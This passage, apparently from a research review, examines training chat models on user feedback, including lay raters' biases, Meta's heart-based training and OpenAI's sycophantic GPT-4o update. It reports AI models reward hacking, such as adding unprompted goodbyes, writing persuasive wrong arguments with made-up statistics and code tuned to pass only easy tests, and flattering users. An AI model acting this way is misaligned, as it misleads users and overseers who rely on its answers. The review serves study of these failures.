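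The study also does not answer Liu and colleagues' main finding, which concerns training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models the user's comment and had them revise answers. They expect but do not show that the benefit would carry over to training, where the model must learn to answer new questions without a comment. The judge's preference for polished answers might explain some of the lower WildBench scores, but the mislabelled complaints might too.

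The two studies also used different baselines. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, only the version written with the complaint started from the rejected answer, which was often a poor one from an older model. That version may have done worse because it stayed too close to the rejected answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave both versions the same starting point, so their study is a better test of the comment itself.

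### Two ways of training on comments

Jin and colleagues did train on comments, using WildChat. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its answers to follow the users' comments, then trained the same model with DPO to prefer the rewrites. For comparison, they trained another copy on new answers it had generated without the comments or its earlier answers as input. A judge model compared the trained models' answers to later requests from 100 of the users with ChatGPT's original answers. The table also shows results on two standard benchmarks.

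| Training | Users' later requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers without comments | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that follow comments | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for answer length. On both benchmarks, training without the comments produced nearly all of the improvement. The comments helped more on the users' own later requests, adding 5.7 points. In a separate study, ten people preferred the model trained on comments to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons, but the study did not separate the effect of the comments from that of the rest of the training.

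The results depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, and applied further quality checks. Without these filters, training improved scores by about 3 points instead of roughly 20. If reward models share the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe, the reward-model filter will remove some genuine user corrections along with the bad ones.

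In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed out where a solution had gone wrong, for instance by saying that step 3 seemed to contain an error. Training on solutions rewritten using these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the mistakes were because human experts had already marked them. The experiment also compared the trained model only with the model before this training, not with one trained on solutions rewritten without comments.

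Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a rewrite nor a label. They run the same model twice over its old answer, once as before and once with the user's next message added to the instructions. For every word of the answer, they calculate how the message changes its probability:

signal = ln [P(word) with the user's next message / P(word) without it]

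Training makes words and punctuation with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, but gives it 0.05 when the complaint is taken into account. The signal is ln (0.05 / 0.60) = −2.48, so training strongly discourages the comma. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is only 0.05, and training leaves it nearly unchanged. A thumbs down would count against the whole answer, including the correct part.

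This method also avoids some of the difficulty of detecting feedback. In the researchers' examples, the signals were close to zero when the user's next message was unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email.

The gains were consistent for most models but often small. Other researchers had selected about 14,000 WildChat conversations because they contained feedback. Training on these raised Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The model also improved slightly on maths and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points on maths and coding. Selecting conversations helped here too, though this method depended on selection much less than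 Jin and colleagues' rewrites did.

### Corrections and personal wishes

A comment can be sincere and clear but still unsuitable for training a model that everyone uses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If the developer trains the model to give the vegan recipe in reply to the original request, the next person who asks for a pasta recipe will get a vegan one they didn't ask for. A comment that the recipe leaves out the boiling time would be useful for both users.

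To separate the two kinds, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each real complaint should apply to all future users with the same question. It classified only 47.9% as applying to all of them. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and could not judge the rest. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter, so personal wishes may have contributed to their weak results on WildBench.

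Users' wishes also conflict. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. About half (49.9%) wanted long, informative answers, while 36.0% wanted concise ones. Expert-level answers were preferred by 59.8%, and answers suitable for beginners by 24.1%. If a developer trains a single model on all users' comments, its answers will tend to suit the larger group.

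Jin and colleagues address this by including a summary of the user's preferences with each request during training, so that the model learns to associate a wish with the kind of person who has it. When the trained model was also given a summary when answering, the judge preferred its answers for fit with the user in 62.5% of comparisons, up from 54.6% without one. Its score for following the request fell slightly, from 45.5% to 44.5%.

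Kleine Buening and colleagues instead adapt the model to one user as the conversation continues. After 200 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in more than 95% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed, the model adjusted. The same language model played the user and judged the answers, so the test shows that the method can learn a consistent preference, but real users are less predictable. The researchers acknowledge that the method alone cannot distinguish honest comments from attempts to manipulate the model.

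A question-answering system can apply a preference for shorter answers only to the user who expressed it, but a correction to the length of a mountain range should apply to everyone if it is true. Gemini's filter tests whether a comment should apply to all users, but it does not establish whether a correction is true, so a confident false one can pass as easily as a true one.

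## What do raters reward when they cannot check the answer?

People mostly ask questions because they don't know the answers. A user who asks how long a mountain range is and reads "about 7,000 km" can see that the reply is a length and sounds confident, but can't tell whether it is true without a source on the screen. Researchers call someone who lacks the knowledge to check an answer a lay rater. Whether someone is a lay rater depends on the subject, so a lawyer is a lay rater of medical advice.

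A lay rater's thumbs up partly reflects whether the answer is correct, but it also reflects how fluent, confident and long the answer is, whether it cites anything, and whether it fits what the rater already believed. These features are some evidence of correctness, since people who know a subject often write about it clearly and cite good sources. But a language model can produce all of them just as easily for a false answer.

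### Noise and shared bias

Averaging many ratings tends to cancel out errors that differ from person to person, such as misreading the answer or clicking the wrong thumb, but not errors that most raters make in the same direction. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, describes several biases that can mislead all or most annotators. For instance, people who see a text on its own, as users of a released system usually do, may rate it too highly because they don't think of better alternatives.

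The difference shows in the expected squared error of an average rating:

expected squared error = b² + s² / n

The average of ratings from n independent raters has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n, where b is the bias the raters share and s is the typical size of their individual errors. Suppose people overrate confident answers by half a point on a five-point scale, and their individual errors are typically one point. A single rating has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. With 100 ratings it falls to 0.26, but more ratings can never bring it below 0.25. Simulations that reverse ratings at random, like those of Gao and colleagues, test only how well a method copes with noise, not with shared bias.

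### How a wrong answer can win

Suppose a system can answer a question in two ways, one confident but wrong and the other correct but hedged. Raters who spot an error click thumbs down. Otherwise they like a confident answer 80% of the time and a hedged one 60% of the time. If each rater has a probability d of spotting the error, the two answers get these shares of likes:

confident wrong answer: 0.8 × (1 − d)

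hedged correct answer: 0.6

If 60% of raters like the correct answer, and 80% of those who miss the error in the wrong answer like it while those who spot the error do not, the wrong answer gets more likes whenever fewer than 25% of raters spot the error. For example, if 10% spot it, 72% of raters like the wrong answer.

Collecting more ratings makes this wrong ranking more likely. With 10 ratings of each answer, the wrong answer gets more likes about 63% of the time. This rises to about 96% with 100 ratings of each, and to nearly 100% with 1,000.

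The threshold depends on how much raters dislike hedging. If they liked hedged answers 75% of the time, the wrong answer would win only if fewer than about 6% of raters spotted the error. If both answers were equally confident, raters would like the correct one 80% of the time and the wrong one 72%, and with 1,000 ratings of each, the correct answer would almost always score higher. Raters who rarely notice mistakes can therefore still provide useful data, as long as the answers they rate are about equally attractive in other ways.

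### Confidence and prior belief

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of a confident tone using models that are now out of date. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 1,500 texts from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each text sounded. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 texts themselves.

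The crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with no instruction about tone, even though the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated, at 0.68, but this does not show that assertiveness raises quality ratings, since good answers may sound more assertive. The error counts are better evidence because the instructions determined the tone, though the researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

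In another experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings with the errors that other crowdworkers had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Asking about facts directly did not fully solve the problem. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors when the text they saw had been written by a model for a different request, even though they were told to judge facts independently of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match.

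Participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) were less confident in an answer if its explanation included "I am not sure" than if it included "I am somewhat sure". This is reasonable if the model's wording reflects how likely it is to be right. Training on ratings can break that link by rewarding confident wording whether or not the answer is correct.

Raters' confidence is not a reliable guide to which ratings to trust. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used retrieved passages, generated explanations or both to judge whether claims were true. When their judgments were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

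An answer can also seem right because it matches a common misconception. Kim and colleagues used questions that most people get wrong. Participants who saw only Theta's answer were more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, and they spent less time on the question (about 53 seconds against 63). The researchers warn that this result probably reflects their choice of questions. Still, users may mark down correct answers in subjects where misconceptions are common.

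The example of the two answers assumed that no rater would mistake the correct answer for an error. If 10% did, the correct answer's share of likes would fall from 60% to 54%, and the wrong answer would get more likes whenever fewer than 32.5% of raters spotted its mistake. A system trained on such ratings could learn to tell people what they already believe, which is a form of sycophancy.

### Length and citations

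Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied what real users prefer when a system searches the web before answering. For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public website asked their own questions and saw answers from two unnamed models side by side. They cast 12,652 votes. The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner of each comparison from the strength of the two models and the features of their answers:

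P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + β × difference in the feature)

As in KTO, σ is the logistic function, but β here measures how strongly a feature such as length is associated with winning. The researchers put each feature on a standard scale. If two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer on this scale has a 58% chance of winning (β = 0.334), and an answer with one unit more citations has a 55% chance (β = 0.209).

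The researchers then used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. The model split each answer into claims and compared every claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported their claims had a β of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a β of 0.27, so either kind would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

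Users apparently gave credit for citations without checking the sources. The votes can't prove this, because users may have liked answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. Controlled experiments offer stronger evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found the citations unhelpful or because people with doubts are more likely to check. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a representative sample of Americans, links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

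Sources helped people reject wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But if users reward irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, training on their votes will teach a system to add citations but not to choose relevant ones.

A preference for longer answers is easier to defend. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that language models' answers to medical questions tended to be longer than physicians'. Evaluators often judged the models' answers more complete, and patients often appreciated the extra detail. Search Arena's users rewarded length less than half as strongly when a question asked for a single fact (β = 0.156).

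Extra detail may not help people judge whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct.

### Lay and expert ratings of medical and legal answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared laypeople's ratings with those of physicians in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. In the main experiment, 96 laypeople each rated answers to ten questions, one answer per question, as if they were the patients. They did not know who had written each answer.

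| Answer written by | Called valid | Easy to understand (1–5) | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.48 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.97 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants found both the accurate and the inaccurate AI answers significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers. They also rated the accurate AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy, but the inaccurate ones did not differ significantly from the doctors' on either measure. The three kinds of answer were of similar length, so length probably does not explain the ratings, but typing errors might. One doctor's advice on taping fingers for American football contains "iif", "can gt" and "circulaiton".

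If the figures are taken at face value, a lay rater's approval is weak evidence that an answer is accurate. If half of a system's answers are accurate, an answer that one of these raters calls valid has a 52% chance of being accurate (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.87)). Rejection is more informative, though these raters seldom rejected an answer. An answer that one of them calls invalid has a 72% chance of being inaccurate (0.13 / (0.13 + 0.05)).

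The "low accuracy" label is open to doubt. An answer could receive it if most of the physicians replied "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. Three of the four physicians later compared the AI's answers with doctors' answers, knowing who had written each, and rated the AI's well below the doctors'. Six other physicians who did not know the source rated the two about equally. If knowing the source also affected the original labels, some "low accuracy" answers were better than their label, and the laypeople were less gullible than the paper's title implies.

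A smaller comparison using newer models had similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably with little difference. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians judged those answers more accurate and complete. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence that training on lay ratings might favour simpler but less accurate answers.

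The best evidence on legal advice comes from *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024). British lawyers and GPT-4o answered the same 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law. People living in the UK then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. Fifty people who did not know the source gave GPT-4o's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 for GPT-4o and 6.82 for the lawyers. Another 50 people, who knew the source, rated the two about equally (7.42 and 7.30).

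The researchers did not measure whether the advice was correct, so the results don't show that people preferred worse advice. But the examples suggest why a layperson would struggle to judge it. One person asked about a metal fence that their council had refused to permit. GPT-4o cited sections of two planning acts and advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission and that its material matters only in special cases, such as listed buildings or conservation areas. Both answers mention legislation and sound authoritative, so a reader who doesn't know planning law can't tell which one has identified the main issue.

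Laypeople sometimes trust physicians' answers more than a chatbot's. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies that a chatbot and physicians wrote to people with cancer. The panel trusted the two about equally on general education about the disease, but on medical decisions it rated the chatbot's replies untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies.

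People can also agree on which answer is better without agreeing on what is wrong with the other. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared 70 pairs of answers about medicines, one by a physician and one by ChatGPT. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. Yet they reported false information in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers respectively, and often disagreed about which answers contained it. This suggests that preferences can be reliable even when reports of specific errors are not, though the result may not extend to most users, who presumably know less about medicines than the beginner did.

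### What a model learns when checking takes too long

A rater may have everything needed to check an answer except the time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They looked for reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually uses a reward model. In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without making the improvement the reward was meant to measure.

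"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports an experiment with two small models, one trained to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two options and argued for its choice. One version of it learned from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly tried a few simple tests.

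The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers to check the answers and 10 students to check the programs. The readers had three minutes per question to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

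| Task and source of reward | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | Wrong output accepted after RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose even though the models gave hardly any more correct answers. After the models were trained on judgments of arguments, readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time. Noise alone would not push the error rate above 50%, so something in the arguments was leading readers toward the wrong verdict.

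Before RLHF, the model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, and it might start out defending one option and end up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and a reader commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed all of the three to five tests that people tried.

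Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, and in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. The answering model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward model could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

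The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment using complete passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they made the missing information unavailable again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the experiment with human readers or retrain the other two models. In the programming task, the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics did not think this would explain most of the effect.

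Wen's team defended the setup as realistic in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model because many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. The critics object that the original paper did not mention this choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

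The original study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But its human results show that readers with three minutes and a bonus for being right can accept most of a persuasive model's wrong answers. Together, the two sets of training runs also suggest that the effect of user feedback depends on how much information it carries about correctness. The model learned to persuade when the reward carried almost no such information, but learned to answer the question when both it and the reward model had the passage. Ratings from users who can't check an answer are closer to the first case, although some users will know enough to notice a mistake.

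*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (choosing true statements that leave a false impression).

### What users know that experts do not

Experts lack some of the information that users have. Someone who asks how to remove a stain knows the fabric, how much time they have and what they have already tried, but may not mention any of it. Miroyan and colleagues make this point about their voters. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. Some of the disagreements were presumably users' mistakes, but in others the user may have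 been right about what they needed.

Outside raters who don't know what the asker wants may also judge answers by superficial qualities such as style. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) took questions that left this out and added invented details, written as follow-up questions and answers. With these details, evaluators relied on superficial qualities 5 to 7 percentage points less often. Users know the real context from the start, so replacing them with hired experts could reduce some errors and introduce others.

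Users may also be the only people who find out whether the advice worked. If an assistant explains how to connect a printer, the person beside the printer can test the instructions in a minute. An engineer reading the conversation later might consider them correct without knowing that that printer lacks the necessary button. But a successful test is good evidence only about what the user tried. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs and still approved almost half of the faulty ones that the model wrote after RLHF.

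### When lay ratings are good evidence

Lay ratings are good evidence when users can observe what they are judging. Users can tell whether an answer addressed their question, whether they understood it, and whether it was in the language or format they wanted. They are also the best judges of matters of taste, such as which of two birthday messages sounds more like them.

Raters can also judge correctness if checking is quick. A person who sees the passage on Aconcagua beside the answer can find the length of the mountain range in a few seconds. Someone who asks how to rotate a page in a document can tell whether the instructions work by trying them. If the system asks for a rating as soon as the answer appears, users can only predict whether the instructions will work.

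Ratings are much weaker evidence of correctness when users would need specialist knowledge, a long document or months of waiting to find a mistake. Someone wrongly told that they need permission for a metal fence may never learn that they didn't, and someone who follows wrong advice about a medicine may recover anyway and be grateful. A developer could still use their ratings to learn whether the advice was clear.

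## What happens when a chat assistant is trained to win its users' approval?

Users who cannot check an answer may reward it for sounding right. They may also reward an assistant for agreeing with them, praising them or cheering them up, even when its advice is poor. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained a chat assistant on its users' approval. These are the companies' own accounts, but both include failures that a company would have little reason to invent.

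### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe training the assistant to earn more hearts. They argue that hired annotators follow the developer's guidelines and may not want what everyday users want.

The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were more strongly linked to people coming back. New users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the rate of thumbs up was linked to 5% higher odds, and in the rate of thumbs down to 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but someone who enjoys chatting to an AI may both give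 more hearts and return more often. The link therefore does not show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled one million examples in which 10% of the replies had a heart, and trained a reward model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would get one. They labelled every reply without a heart as negative, including those that users had liked without reacting.

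Raising the share of hearts in the training examples from 0.1% to 10% makes the reward model overestimate the chance of a heart. The odds of a heart are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111 in the training examples but 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.001 in real use, about 111 times lower. A predicted chance of 50% therefore corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This does not affect the choice between replies, because their order stays the same.

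The researchers then trained the assistant itself. It generated four replies to a prompt, a reward model scored them, and the assistant learned from the selected reply. A second reward model scored helpfulness, using annotators' choices between pairs of replies, and a third scored safety. The researchers trained three versions of the assistant, which all had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety and differed only in the weight on hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

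| Measure | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000, so more than 99.8% of replies still got no heart.

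Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they increased hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. Their results show that both got slightly worse, though the assistant also refused fewer acceptable requests. They describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because only the differences between scores are meaningful when a reward model learns from pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would choose the most heart-seeking version's reply over the original's about 44% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 48%. These rough estimates assume that the published scores are the reward model's direct output.

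The clearest change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The assistant also began to end conversations too early. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have received a heart. In a case of reward hacking, the version with the highest weight on hearts learned to add phrases such as "bye, sending love!" when the user wasn't leaving. One user who repeatedly typed gibberish got a goodbye every time.

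Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the version with a weight of 0.3. But goodbyes nearly tripled even in the version with a weight of 0.1, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A reply without a follow-up question may suit someone who is about to leave, but it could be less useful to someone who has only partly explained their problem.

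### Predicting hearts and measuring quality

Before using the reward model for training, the researchers checked its predictions against ten versions of the assistant already tested on users. They used it to score each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the version's average score with the change in hearts in the live test. The linear correlation was 0.95. The reward model also judged individual replies fairly well, scoring a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

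These results show that the reward model can predict hearts, but not that hearts measure quality. Suppose users give hearts to 0.2% of goodbyes and 0.1% of other messages, regardless of what the messages say. An assistant that says goodbye in 10% of its messages will get hearts on 0.11% of them, and one that says goodbye in 50% will get hearts on 0.15%. A reward model that only counted goodbyes would predict both rates correctly, even if the second assistant's answers were no better than the first's.

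Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data for such cases barely helped.

The correlation also calls for caution because none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the test could not show what would happen once training rewarded the assistant for exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The predictions still held up reasonably well. The average predicted score rose by 18% and 33% in the two new versions, compared with live increases of 9.7% and 28%, and the differences are within the margin of error. Helpfulness fell anyway, and a better prediction of hearts would not have prevented the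 decline.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model can learn from reactions to single replies, without comparisons. They took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the full pairs. However, as in the main tests of KTO, the labels came from people who had seen both answers.

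### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

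In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

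OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

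Some outside accounts are more definite. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that OpenAI gave user satisfaction more weight and that the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. This interpretation is reasonable, and OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback supports part of it. But neither of OpenAI's posts compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the new thumbs reward, so they do not show how much of the problem came from that reward.

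OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use with those of people using the old one. The results suggested that people liked the update. But OpenAI had partly trained the model on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, a test that counts those ratings will make a more flattering model look better.

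OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. This may be difficult, because a person's decision to return next month depends on much more than one answer. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict than an immediate reaction.

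### Do people prefer an assistant that takes their side?

Controlled experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that users reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

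The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of an affirming reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

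| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to affirming replies, which also made them less willing to apologise or change. They trusted the affirming AI more, and often described it as objective or honest. When they wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

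Labeling replies as AI-written might not help much. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much. Making the wording warmer or more neutral did not change its influence either.

The comparison was stark, however. Both assistants in the live chat were versions of GPT-4o, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People may prefer support to condemnation without preferring it to a tactful answer that considers both sides. The researchers did try neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

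The live chat also had no independent judgment of who was right. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case the disapproving AI gave the worse advice and deserved its lower rating. The experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence that people reward bad advice, because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, although they can be mistaken too.

Cheng and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made language models more sycophantic. Their experiments support one step of this argument, that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm them. They did not train a model on the ratings, so they did not test whether doing so would make it more sycophantic.

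Ratings from a released product show a similar pattern. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for conversations in which Claude might leave users with false beliefs, or make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. Severe distortion of a user's beliefs was possible in only 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, most often because Claude had validated what the user already believed. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

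A language model identified the risky conversations. The people who have them may rate differently from other users, so the higher approval might reflect the users or the subject more than the risky behaviour itself. But some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". If they had clicked thumbs up when they received the draft, that positive rating would have stayed in the data.

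### Learning which users to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that even when only a few users reward bad advice, a model can learn to recognise those users and treat them differently, so everyone else's ratings may not outweigh theirs.

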